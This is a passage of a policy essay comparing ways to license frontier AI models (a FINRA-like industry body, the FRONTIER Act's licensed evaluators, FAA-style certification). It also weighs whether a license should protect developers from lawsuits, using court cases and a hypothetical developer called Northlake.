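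FINRA generally needs the SEC's approval before a new rule takes effect, because Congress can't give a private group the power to make law on its own. The SEC may also add to FINRA's rules or delete them, though it rarely does. FINRA's board has 12 public governors, who can't have a material business relationship with a member firm, and 10 from the industry. The firms therefore help write their own rules but don't have a majority on the board. Congress has used similar bodies to regulate futures trading, electric grid reliability and horse racing.

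### The plan for an AI version

Thomas, who has worked at the White House budget office and at technology start-ups, proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026. In June, Google proposed the same structure in a policy paper and called the body a "FARO". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called in a July essay for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. He told Axios he wanted it working before the end of the year. His company would have to obey the body's rules, but if the body were set up like FINRA, the company would also help choose part of its board.

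Days later, Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. The regulator would report to the SEC, and Wall Street and Silicon Valley would jointly set safety standards. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. Anthropic and OpenAI had objected to the June restrictions, and this plan offered them more predictable treatment. Altman and Elon Musk, who rarely agree, both praised Hassabis's recommendations.

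The administration circulated a draft executive order to create the body, but the work then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang stalled a plan for an industry-funded regulator by raising their concerns with Trump. In September, Bessent himself raised an obvious objection to a lab-funded regulator when he told a House committee, "We can't let these large labs have regulatory capture", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

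An executive order could not have created a full FINRA for AI. Congress would have to make membership compulsory and the rules binding, and exempt developers from antitrust law when they cooperate on safety. Until then, Thomas suggests, the president could sponsor a voluntary body and require companies that sell AI to the government to follow that body's standards.

Thomas's version would require any developer with a model trained on 10^26 FLOP or more to join, and the developer's models would have to pass safety evaluations before deployment, including for internal use. The body could therefore license models much as an FAA-style agency would. Thomas also suggests licensing the safety officers who sign off on a developer's evaluations, a rough counterpart to the FAA's certificates for mechanics. American companies could deploy an open-weight model only if it was on a government registry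 of models that had passed the tests.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan chose competing evaluators over a single body. They introduced their bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23, after publishing a much longer draft in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by their size over the previous three years, and each group also has the duties of the groups above it in the table.

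| Developer | Revenue and AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any, with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor each year to check |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

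A large developer's auditor checks only whether the company kept its promises. The licensed evaluator, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, must also decide whether those promises were good enough. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the evaluators. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing their tests, staff qualifications and how they will keep up with new technology.

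Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, found a gap in the size rules. A company could spend well over $10 billion on research before earning anything, and it would not need a licensed evaluator because it would not meet the revenue threshold. He would make either research spending or revenue enough to require one. He would also let the Under Secretary lower the compute threshold, since the bill allows only increases.

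The bill's standard of safety is closer to the FDA's than to the FAA's. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An evaluator might have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of a deadly attack, and two honest evaluators could reach opposite conclusions.

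Suppose the evaluator finds that Heron's safeguards are too weak. It sends its report to the Under Secretary and to Northlake, the invented developer, at the same time. Northlake then has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the evaluator has another seven to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Northlake must send the government a summary that includes the evaluator's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the evaluator's report. Northlake can be fined up to $1 million a day for missing these deadlines or misleading the government, but the bill sets no express penalty for leaving the weakness in place, and Heron stays on the market throughout.

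The bill also does not require anyone's approval before a release. Only the Commerce Secretary can stop a model, and only by finding an imminent catastrophic risk. An evaluator that discovers such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then immediately suspend the model's development, release or internal use, without a hearing if the danger is too urgent to wait for one. This first order lasts up to 45 days, and a final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed. Northlake could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. It could not go to court until the order became final, except to bring constitutional claims.

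This section of the bill would also be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out some repeats of the June export letter to Anthropic, but perhaps not all, because officials could still cite a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign military.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the evaluator model, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Trahan's revisions of November 19 would let federal officials order such fixes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Northlake would then have to repair Heron's safeguards or defy an order, but it still wouldn't need permission to release the model. Saxena (2026) reported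 in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote. By November 29, Trahan had released only a summary of her revisions.

### Audits under state law and the White House accord

State lawmakers have already debated whether to require outside reviews. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, New York's RAISE Act initially included such a requirement, and California legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025, but both were removed before the final text. Both laws require developers only to disclose whether they used an outside reviewer. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, which mandates annual independent audits from 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the negotiations over that law.

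The Illinois auditors will check whether a developer follows its safeguards, which is closer to the FRONTIER Act's duty for large developers than to its evaluation of very large ones. As introduced, the federal bill would probably displace the Illinois requirement because it bars states from imposing new auditing duties on developers, though Trahan's revision might not. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would instead have AI auditors enroll with the state.

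The White House accord of September 2026 also relies on outside auditors. The signatories are due to hire them by the end of the year, so these audits could begin well before those in Illinois. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that dislikes its auditor's conclusions can leave.

### Agency and private body compared

| | FAA-style agency | Thomas's industry body | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
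|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the requirements | The agency | The body, with its supervisor's approval | Congress sets a general standard, and evaluators propose the tests |
| Who examines the developer | Government staff, with some help from the company's | The body's own staff | An evaluator that the developer hires |
| Who pays | Congress, perhaps with industry fees | Computing providers, through a compulsory charge | The developer |
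| Must a model pass before release? | Yes | Yes | No |

The clearest advantage of private bodies is pay. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, and he doubts that Congress would ever let a civil servant earn that much. He concedes that Congress could in theory give an agency higher pay, industry funding and faster procedures, but says it has never done so. That is slightly overstated, because industry fees already fund most of the FDA's work on human drugs. Higher pay also doesn't create more experts. King expects former employees of AI companies to join the new evaluators, yet the evaluators must prove their independence from the industry.

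The argument that private bodies would act faster is weaker. ARI argues that no private market for independent evaluation exists yet, so the government must do the work first and hand it over gradually. The FRONTIER Act's deadlines support this. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, the largest developers would have a year after the first license to hire an evaluator, and the evaluator's first report could take another six months. The public might wait two years for that report, even if Commerce issued a license on the day it finished its rules. CAISI, by contrast, examined GPT-5.6 within weeks. Private experts may still be faster at revising tests once they have started.

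A private board could be more independent of the White House. Thomas writes that after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, but could not remove the board of a private body. The president would still control the department that approves the body's rules and budget. Thomas would therefore limit how far the department could rewrite a rule, and let courts review disputes.

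Independence from the industry is harder to protect. Thomas would give independent governors a majority of two or three seats, and no new independent governor could join without support from both the independent and the industry members. This would exclude obvious partisans but would also give the companies a veto over the people meant to restrain them. To stop the body from writing weak rules and leaving them unchanged, the supervisor could demand a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the response was inadequate. The government would need its own experts to judge whether the response was adequate.

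ARI would never let private evaluators replace the government's final authority. It notes that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. If a private body makes the same kind of mistake, voters can't remove its board. The FRONTIER Act would also protect evaluators from most lawsuits. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, most firms might refuse the work, because a single catastrophe could bankrupt them.

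### Choosing a lenient evaluator

One advantage of a single industry body over competing evaluators is that developers can't shop around for a lenient one. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers choose and pay their own evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks likewise chose and paid the agencies that rated the mortgage securities they created, and many top-rated securities later failed.

Suppose there are five licensed evaluators, and each has an 80 percent chance of objecting to a certain weak safeguard, whatever the others decide. An evaluator picked at random would miss the weakness one time in five. But a developer that knew their views in advance could hire one that wouldn't object with probability

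1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67,

or two times in three. With ten evaluators, the figure rises to 89 percent. A larger market, which supporters of the bill want, would therefore make shopping easier.

King thinks competition will reward quality, because no developer wants an evaluator with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, and Commerce can revoke a license for biased or shoddy work. But developers also have reason to like an evaluator that is quick, cheap and easily satisfied. The market would have only a handful of very large customers, so an evaluator that offended one could lose a fifth of its possible business. The evaluator's staff would be less exposed to pressure than the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, because the developer couldn't fire them, but the developer could hire another firm next time.

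The bill contains some protection. A developer can't hide a bad report, because the government receives it at the same time. The Under Secretary can order a new assessment to check an earlier one. If models that an evaluator verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, the Under Secretary must revoke the evaluator's license, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix. This gives evaluators a strong reason to report what they find. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient evaluator might collect fees for years before anyone discovered its mistakes.

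Random assignment would stop developers from choosing their evaluators. Some evaluators would have to learn a complicated company from scratch, so the government might assign each one for two or three years before rotating them. Random assignment doesn't help if every evaluator is too lenient, and it could assign the least competent evaluator to the most dangerous model.

Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators. Thomas's charge on computing providers would work similarly for his industry body, with upper and lower limits set by statute. A common fund alone would do little about shopping, because an evaluator would still earn nothing unless a developer chose it, so it needs to be combined with random assignment.

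The government could also rate evaluators by giving each one a test model with hidden weaknesses and publishing how many it found. But if developers could still choose their evaluator, published ratings might show them which one was the least thorough. The ratings would be more useful for deciding which evaluators keep their licenses. Commerce would need skilled testers to build the test models and check the results, so it would still have to hire some of the engineers that the private system was supposed to supply.

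## Has certification slowed aircraft design, and would it slow AI?

Approval takes time and money, whether government engineers or private evaluators examine the model. Critics of licensing think aviation shows how these demands affect an industry over several decades. In their view, airliners are safe partly because they hardly change. Thousands of aircraft with the same basic shape have flown since the 1960s, so engineers know how they fail, and a manufacturer that keeps the shape has less to prove. AI developers replace their models every few months, so an agency that favored familiar designs might make AI safer mainly by stopping it from changing.

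People who argue that licensing would slow AI usually have regulators other than the FAA in mind. In August 2026, David Sacks said Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license drivers and cars. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports his prediction that it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". The R Street Institute warned of "technological stagnation" when criticizing the idea of an FDA for algorithms. In *The Regulatory Frontier* (Naval, 2026), a podcast discussion, the investor Naval Ravikant credited AI's progress to the absence of regulation and said that once the government regulates frontier models, "that stops as well". The detailed evidence about aircraft comes from writers who want to reform the FAA.

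### Airliners

Mislav Tolusic, of the venture capital firm Marlinspike, argued in the magazine *Aerospace America* that the cost of FAA approval discourages new aircraft designs. Boeing still sells versions of the 737, a design from the 1960s, and its newer airliners are also tubes with wings. By his account, certification takes five to nine years for a new aircraft and three to five for a change to an existing one. A manufacturer can therefore save years by amending an old certificate, as Boeing did for the 737 MAX. Boeing tested small blended-wing aircraft, whose bodies merge into their wings, but kept improving its older designs.

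His cost figures give his argument less support. In 2004 dollars, the propeller-driven DC-6 cost $144 million to develop, the Boeing 707 $1.3 billion and the Boeing 787 $13.4 billion. The 707 cost nine times as much as the DC-6, yet it entered service in 1958, the year Congress created the FAA. An earlier federal agency had certified aircraft, but a larger, faster jet would have cost more to develop under any regulator. Tolusic doesn't separate certification from other development costs, so his figures can't show how much the FAA added.

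He also notes that the 787 cruises at 488 knots, slower than the 707's 525. Physics explains much of the difference, because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound and a slightly slower jet burns less fuel. The FAA did close off one kind of aircraft in 1973, when it banned civil supersonic flight over land. But that rule limited where aircraft could fly, and the FAA still certified Concorde in 1979, though only 14 ever entered airline service.

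Airlines have their own reasons to prefer familiar aircraft. A common fleet lets them share pilots, mechanics and spare parts, which is partly why Southwest wanted a MAX that needed no simulator training. Boeing and Airbus also face little pressure from new competitors. Tolusic attributes their dominance to regulation, but developing a new airliner costs more than $10 billion, which would deter most companies even if approval were free.

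Airliners have also improved a great deal under certification. To carry the same load the same distance, a new one burns roughly 40 percent less fuel than one delivered in 1970. About half of the Boeing 787's weight is composite material. Computers have relayed the pilot's commands to the control surfaces since the Airbus A320 of 1988, and engines have become reliable enough for twin-engine airliners to cross oceans. Certification may have discouraged new shapes, but it did not prevent these changes to materials, engines and controls.

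Certification may even have helped create the market for air travel. In the 1920s, aviation leaders themselves asked for federal regulation because they thought people would not fly without it. Engineers Ireland's *Highest of safety standards* cites an NTSB official's count of 51 accidents in 1929, equivalent to about 7,000 a year today. Congress had passed the first licensing law three years earlier, so the law did not make flying safe quickly. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that documentation and outside checks of aircraft software encouraged innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability. That is plausible but as hard to prove as the critics' claim, because there is no large airline industry that grew up without certification to compare against.

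### Small aircraft

Small aircraft look like a better case for the critics. Cessna still sells the 172, which it introduced in 1956. In FEE's *How the FAA Is Keeping Flying Cars in Science Fiction* (2024), the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok writes that manufacturers shipped 18,000 general aviation aircraft in 1979, up from under 4,000 in 1950. They now deliver about 3,000 airplanes a year worldwide. (Tabarrok describes a thirtyfold fall, which is far too large for the industry as a whole.)

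Tabarrok calls approval before sale "the major cause" of the stagnation. Carmakers also have to meet long and detailed safety rules, but they can sell a new model before the government has checked it. If the car breaks the rules, the government orders a recall and imposes fines. Tabarrok would keep the standards for small aircraft and enforce them the same way. He thinks the present system makes the FAA too cautious, because people blame the agency when an aircraft it approved goes wrong.

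The dates don't fit his explanation well. The government had been approving designs since the 1920s, and production more than quadrupled under that system before collapsing, so something else must have changed around 1980. Tabarrok himself reports that manufacturers' liability insurance premiums rose from $24 million in 1978 to $210 million within a few years, a problem that Congress addressed in 1994 by limiting lawsuits over older aircraft. The early 1980s also brought a recession and very high interest rates.

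Certification may still have made it harder for aircraft sales to recover. If approving a new design costs $50 million, that adds $5,000 to the price of each aircraft when a manufacturer sells 10,000, but $100,000 when it sells 500. Manufacturers in a small market therefore keep producing old models, which gives customers less reason to buy a new airplane.

A reply to Tabarrok in General Aviation News (2024) argued that manufacturers would build nearly the same aircraft without the FAA, because insurers and investors would demand it. It still predicted that innovation would speed up dramatically. Homebuilt aircraft offer a rough test of whether certification slows design, since they don't need a type certificate. Hobbyists were building Burt Rutan's composite airplanes in the 1970s, before certified composite models were common. That supports critics of certification, but homebuilt aircraft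 also have a much higher rate of fatal accidents than certified ones.

The approval process has also slowed the move away from leaded fuel. The United States banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles from 1996, but airports kept selling it for piston airplanes, some of which need its high octane. In 2022, the FAA approved an unleaded replacement for all piston airplanes, which its developer had worked on for more than a decade. Airports were slow to stock the new fuel, and some owners complained that it damaged paint and sealant.

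In 2013 Congress ordered the FAA to rewrite Part 23, the code for small airplanes, and the new version took effect in August 2017. It replaced many detailed requirements with performance-based rules, which state the result a design must achieve and let the manufacturer choose the method. For example, a performance-based rule would require that an engine fire stay out of the cabin for a certain time, where a traditional rule might specify the thickness of a steel firewall. Industry committees write detailed methods for meeting such rules, and the FAA decides which methods to accept. A manufacturer with a new material may need a new test method, but it doesn't have to wait for a new regulation.

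Production has stayed far below its 1979 level since the reform. This suggests that the old rules were not the main obstacle, though the evidence is weak because manufacturers need years to design an airplane under the new rules.

### Air taxis

The FAA had no certification rules written for electric air taxis, which take off vertically under several rotors and then fly on a wing. At a House hearing on December 3, 2025, Troy Nehls, who chairs the aviation subcommittee, said that "no one has a type certificated (TC) aircraft yet", according to Mondaq. Two leading American developers, Joby and Archer, still had no type certificates in mid-November 2026. Both had postponed their first US passenger flights to 2027 (AVweb's *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*).

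Joby had completed three of the five stages of certification by October 30. It said it had done 83 percent of its own work on the fourth stage and that the FAA had done 78 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *JOBY Stock Rises After Hours On Q3 Revenue Beat*. Part of the remaining work was therefore Joby's, and the company planned more of its own flight tests for early 2027. Archer had further to go, because its pilots had not yet taken its aircraft from vertical flight to flight on the wing.

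The FAA did cause some of the uncertainty. In 2022, it decided to certify these aircraft as a special class, although some companies had expected to use Part 23. Executives complained at the 2025 hearing that the FAA hadn't identified standards for new designs and that the process was hard to follow. Missing rules can delay an unfamiliar product as much as strict rules can. A contributor to Fortune (2020) made the same point about AI in aircraft, arguing that the existing rules didn't fit AI and that leaving them unchanged would obstruct the companies the government wanted to help.

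More conventional projects have also been late for several reasons at once. The International Federation of Airworthiness lists licensing disputes, engineering problems and the complexity of compliance as causes, and it criticizes the FAA for relying on spreadsheets and paper.

### What would carry over to AI

AI developers have two advantages over aircraft manufacturers. They can fix software much faster than an engineer can rebuild a flawed prototype, as Breaking Defense points out, and they can spread the cost of approval over millions of customers. But a delay hurts them more, because a model goes out of date much sooner than an airliner. R Street notes that developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, and that some audits would be obsolete before anyone finished them.

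The effect on progress depends on whether a review delays finished models or discourages developers from trying new kinds. Suppose a developer takes six months to build each model and then waits three months for approval. If it builds the next model during the wait, customers still get two a year, each three months late. If it has to learn from customers before starting again, the cycle takes nine months, and it releases four models in three years instead of six. Developers can usually start the next model before the last is approved, so the first case is probably more realistic.

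A review that discourages new kinds of model could do more lasting damage. Suppose a new architecture, or basic design, costs $60 million to try and has a one-in-five chance of producing a model worth $500 million. Without any extra approval cost, the developer can expect to make $40 million on average. Now suppose approval costs $50 million more than it would for a familiar architecture. If the developer has to pay that before learning whether the design works, it can expect to lose $10 million on average, but if it pays only after the design succeeds, it can still expect to make $30 million.

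| When the developer pays the extra $50 million | Expected result of trying the new architecture |
|---|---|
| Never, because no license is required | Gain of $40 million |
| Before release, and only if the model succeeds | Gain of $30 million |
| Before training, whether or not it succeeds | Loss of $10 million |

Requiring approval before training discourages experiments more than requiring it before release, if both approvals cost the same. An agency could avoid this by asking mainly about security and isolation before training, because those checks need not cost more for an unfamiliar architecture. Developers could also try new ideas in models too small to need a license, although an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

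The wording of the rules can also favor current architectures, as aviation's software standard favors conventional programs over neural networks. Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety*, an opinion piece, describes the technology for autonomous flight as robust and certification as the obstacle, though a manufacturer would also use certification to show that the technology is robust. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a survey that found incompatible regulations to be a central obstacle to AI in aviation, and a review that found no single method sufficient for certifying machine learning at every level of risk.

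An AI agency could make a similar mistake by writing its tests around the models of 2026. If it required evaluators to read a model's chain of thought, a model that reasoned without words could not pass, even if other evidence suggested it was safe. A certificate for fixed weights would exclude a model that keeps learning after release. *Static vs. Dynamic* explains that regulators like fixed systems because one that works today will behave the same way in ten years. Such rules would encourage developers to invest in designs that the tests already fit. Some of this bias may be worth keeping, since people can more easily catch misbehavior in a model whose reasoning they can read. But the agency should adopt it deliberately and reconsider it when new architectures appear.

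Public trust may matter less to AI companies than it did to the early airlines. Hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots that no government had certified. But hospitals and electricity companies have more to lose if an AI system fails, so a credible approval might make them more willing to buy one.

### Making approval cheaper

Performance-based rules would reduce the bias toward current architectures. In the hypothetical Heron example, the limit on how much a model may help a novice applies to any kind of model, though such a rule still needs a reliable test.

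The Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act, a bipartisan bill of February 2026, aims to reduce uncertainty in the FAA's process. For a new kind of aircraft, the FAA writes issue papers, which record unresolved technical questions and how to settle them. The bill would make the agency say when a manufacturer needs an issue paper, publish expected times for each stage, and explain which work it can delegate. A Senate committee approved an amended version on July 22, with three votes against, but no House committee had yet voted on the House version. Nehls, its House sponsor, argued in Flying's *Clearing America’s Runway for the Future of Aviation* that uncertainty can be as hard on innovators as the length of the process. Expected times would help companies plan, but they wouldn't fix the shortage of engineers to do the reviews. Aerospace America's *Certifying the Future* says process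 changes alone can't solve that problem.

The FAA also sets lighter rules for aircraft that put fewer people at risk. In July 2025, it raised the weight and speed limits for light-sport aircraft, whose makers can declare compliance with industry standards instead of obtaining a type certificate. Wolfe (2025) writes in *So You Wanted Flying Cars?* that the change also allows new kinds of propulsion. Dourado argues in *Personal aviation is about to get interesting* that looser rules can improve safety over time, because high compliance costs stop engineers from learning through repeated attempts. An AI agency could likewise allow a limited release of an unfamiliar model before a full review. That would work better when the risk is everyday unreliability than when it is help with biological weapons, because a single user with such help could do enormous harm.

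*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) suggests little or no oversight of minor changes to a model and a full evaluation of major ones, based on how the FAA treats modified aircraft. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) would regulate large developers instead of individual models, so a company could try a new architecture without a separate application. Kahn replied to Sacks that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. That comparison fits regulating developers best, because a restaurant doesn't need approval for each new dish. The drawback of regulating developers is that a well-run company can still release a dangerous model.

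AI may itself reduce the work of compliance. Blake Scholl, who runs the supersonic aircraft company Boom, said in *The Regulatory Frontier* that a lightning test plan can run to 200 pages and take months to write, so engineers resist changes to the airplane that would force them to rewrite it. Scholl said his company's AI tool does this work in minutes. Ravikant replied that agencies could receive so many machine-written documents that approvals take even longer.

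## Should a license protect a developer from lawsuits?

A developer that pays for a long government review may want something in return, and the most valuable thing Congress could offer is protection from lawsuits. People harmed by a licensed model then could not win damages from the company that built it. Aircraft manufacturers get little such protection, although the FAA reviews their designs against a far more detailed code than any that exists for AI.

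### What a type certificate is worth in court

The federal aviation statute requires the FAA to set "minimum standards" for aircraft design. It also provides that its remedies are "in addition to any other remedies provided by law". A manufacturer can therefore meet every FAA requirement and still lose a lawsuit under state law, which governs most claims over injuries and defective products.

The leading case on certified designs is *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive*. David Sikkelee died in 2005 when the Cessna 172 he was flying crashed. His widow sued the engine's manufacturer, Lycoming, blaming a badly designed carburetor. A federal trial judge rejected her design claims because the FAA had certified the engine. In 2016, an appeals court in Philadelphia reversed that decision, holding that state product law still applied to aircraft design and that a type certificate showed only that the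 design met a federal baseline.

Lycoming then argued that it could not have obeyed state law, because it needed the FAA's approval to change a certified design. The same court rejected this argument in 2018, because Lycoming could have asked the FAA to approve a better design and there was no clear evidence that the agency would have refused. The Supreme Court declined to review either ruling.

Boeing's certificate for the 737 MAX didn't protect the company from lawsuits. In 2021, it accepted liability for compensatory damages in suits over the Ethiopian Airlines crash.

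Congress has given manufacturers substantial protection from lawsuits only for old, small aircraft. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars most lawsuits against the manufacturer of an aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats once the aircraft is 18 years old, unless it was flying a scheduled passenger service when it crashed. Each replacement part has its own 18-year period. People hurt on the ground can still sue, and so can passengers if the manufacturer knowingly hid required information from the FAA about the defect that caused the accident. In *Sikkelee*, the appeals court noted that the Act would have had little purpose if a type certificate already blocked such lawsuits.

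Victims are much less likely to win a lawsuit against the regulator. In 1973, a fire in a rear lavatory filled a Varig Boeing 707 with smoke near Paris, and more than 120 people died. Families and the airline sued the US government, claiming it had certified the aircraft with a waste compartment that couldn't contain a fire. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the government. Federal law doesn't let people sue over an agency's discretionary policy choices, and the FAA had made such a choice when it decided to spot-check manufacturers' work because it couldn't inspect everything. The Court said manufacturers and operators are responsible for complying with the safety rules.

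The same rule would probably protect an AI agency that approved a dangerous model. If Congress also protected the developer, victims might have nobody left to sue except the attacker.

### Devices, drugs and reactors

Congress made a different choice for medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst while a doctor was treating a patient's blocked artery. The FDA had approved the catheter after its most demanding review. The Supreme Court ruled that the patient couldn't sue under state law over the catheter's design, because the device statute forbids state "requirements" that differ from federal ones, and a jury's verdict can impose such a requirement. Patients can still sue a manufacturer that broke the FDA's rules.

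The depth of the review mattered. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each of these applications. In 1996, the Court had refused the same protection to a device that went through a quicker review. The FDA spent an average of 20 hours on reviews of that kind and mainly checked whether the device resembled one already on sale.

A year after *Riegel*, the Court ruled against a drug company in *Wyeth v. Levine*. Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm after a risky injection of Wyeth's anti-nausea drug. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the agency's permission, and Congress had not enacted a clause for drugs like the one it enacted for devices. The Court also noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, while manufacturers had better access to information about new risks.

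Nuclear power combines limited liability with guaranteed payment. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, each large power plant site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, operators across the country must contribute up to about $166 million for each reactor they own. With about 95 reactors, the total is roughly

$0.5 billion + 95 × $0.166 billion ≈ $16 billion.

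The industry owes nothing beyond that limit, and Congress has promised to consider further compensation. After a serious enough release of radiation, operators must give up certain legal defenses, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

### One attack under three rules

An AI licensing law could treat the license as a full defense, as evidence that the developer took reasonable care, or as no defense.

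Suppose Northlake, the invented developer, holds a license for its model Heron. Criminals abroad use Heron to write software that destroys computers, records and equipment worth $2 billion at several hundred American hospitals. Two months earlier, Northlake's engineers had found that requests worded a certain way got past Heron's cyber filter. They put off fixing the flaw until the next version because an immediate fix would have blocked many legitimate customers. The agency didn't know about the flaw.

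The police never catch the attackers. The hospitals' own insurance covers $600 million of the damage, and Northlake has $400 million of liability insurance. To win, the hospitals must show that the attack would have failed without Heron and persuade a court that a developer can be responsible for a stranger's crime. The table covers the case in which they do both and no other company shares the blame.

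| Effect of the license | What else the hospitals must prove | Northlake's side pays | The hospitals' side bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full defense | Nothing would help them | $0 | $2 billion |
| Evidence of reasonable care | That Northlake was careless despite its license | $2 billion if they succeed, otherwise $0 | $0 if they succeed, otherwise $2 billion |
| No defense, under ordinary negligence law | That Northlake was careless | The same | The same |
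| No defense, under strict liability | Nothing about carelessness | $2 billion | $0 |

When Northlake and its insurer pay, the insurer provides $400 million and Northlake provides $1.6 billion. Of that $2 billion, $600 million would normally reimburse the hospitals' insurers. Under a full defense, those insurers can't recover that money, and the hospitals have to cover the remaining $1.4 billion themselves. The hospitals would probably raise prices or cut services, so patients would bear part of the loss.

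The second and third rules differ mainly in what the jury hears. If the license counts as evidence, Northlake can argue that government experts examined its safeguards and found them adequate, and the hospitals can respond that those experts never saw the flaw.

The choice of rule also affects whether Northlake makes the repair in time. Suppose that an immediate repair costs $12 million in lost business and cuts the chance of such an attack from 2 percent to 1 percent. Under a full defense, Northlake gains nothing in court by spending the money. If the license is only evidence, suppose that Northlake has an even chance of losing the lawsuit without the repair and no chance with it. The repair then saves it an expected

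0.02 × 0.5 × $2 billion = $20 million.

Under strict liability, Northlake pays for every attack, so the repair saves it (0.02 − 0.01) × $2 billion, which is also $20 million. Under either of these rules, the repair is worth making.

### Whom the proposals protect

In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic rejected lawsuit protection for licensed or compliant developers, although the company would have benefited from it. Anthropic wrote that compliance with a federal system should not by itself confer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. A safe harbor protects a company from some liability if it has met stated conditions. Anthropic also asked Congress not to displace lawsuits under state statutes or common law, which is the law judges develop through their decisions.

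Anthropic's later draft bill appears to keep to this position. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said that the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability", in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. This is the company's own description of the draft, which it was already planning to revise. Baker Botts's list of the areas of state law that the draft would override does not include lawsuits.

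According to Khan, OpenAI's blueprint calls for liability for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor". The word "blanket" leaves room for a narrower protection, perhaps for a developer whose model did well in the government's tests. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of 2023 comes closer to making a license no defense, since it would let people sue licensed companies over harm from AI.

The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed evaluators, but not developers, from most lawsuits. The only exception is for death or serious injury, so the hospitals couldn't recover their property losses from Northlake's evaluator, even if the evaluator had deliberately concealed the flaw.

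Fines don't compensate victims, because the government collects them. They may also be small relative to the harm. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that an earlier draft of the federal bill set penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, while state frontier AI laws cap penalties at $1 million to $3 million. The highest state cap is 0.15 percent of the hospitals' loss.

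### California's change of mind

California came closest to giving developers a defense against lawsuits. An early version of its SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI systems. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, a summary on a bill-tracking site, describes a legal presumption that could protect developers sued over a certified model.

The legislature later weakened this protection. Under the June 2026 version, failing to meet one of the state's voluntary standards would not by itself have made anyone liable, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The nonprofit Fathom sponsored the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it.

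The governor signed the final version on September 9, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text, which keeps the June provision and adds a rule for lawsuits over harm from AI. The fact that someone performed an audit under a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". California therefore chose the second rule in the table but applied it to audits instead of licenses.

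The clause refers to any audit that was performed, even if the developer failed it. If an auditor had warned Northlake about Heron's filter, the hospitals could use the clause to introduce the audit as evidence against Northlake. The clause also covers anyone who modifies or uses a model, so a hospital whose AI system harmed a patient might rely on an audit too.

The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says the system is voluntary and the law takes effect on January 1. The state has until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria for choosing independent verification organizations. The act's effect on lawsuits will remain uncertain until the state identifies standards and courts consider audits that follow them.

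### Lawsuits and state regulation

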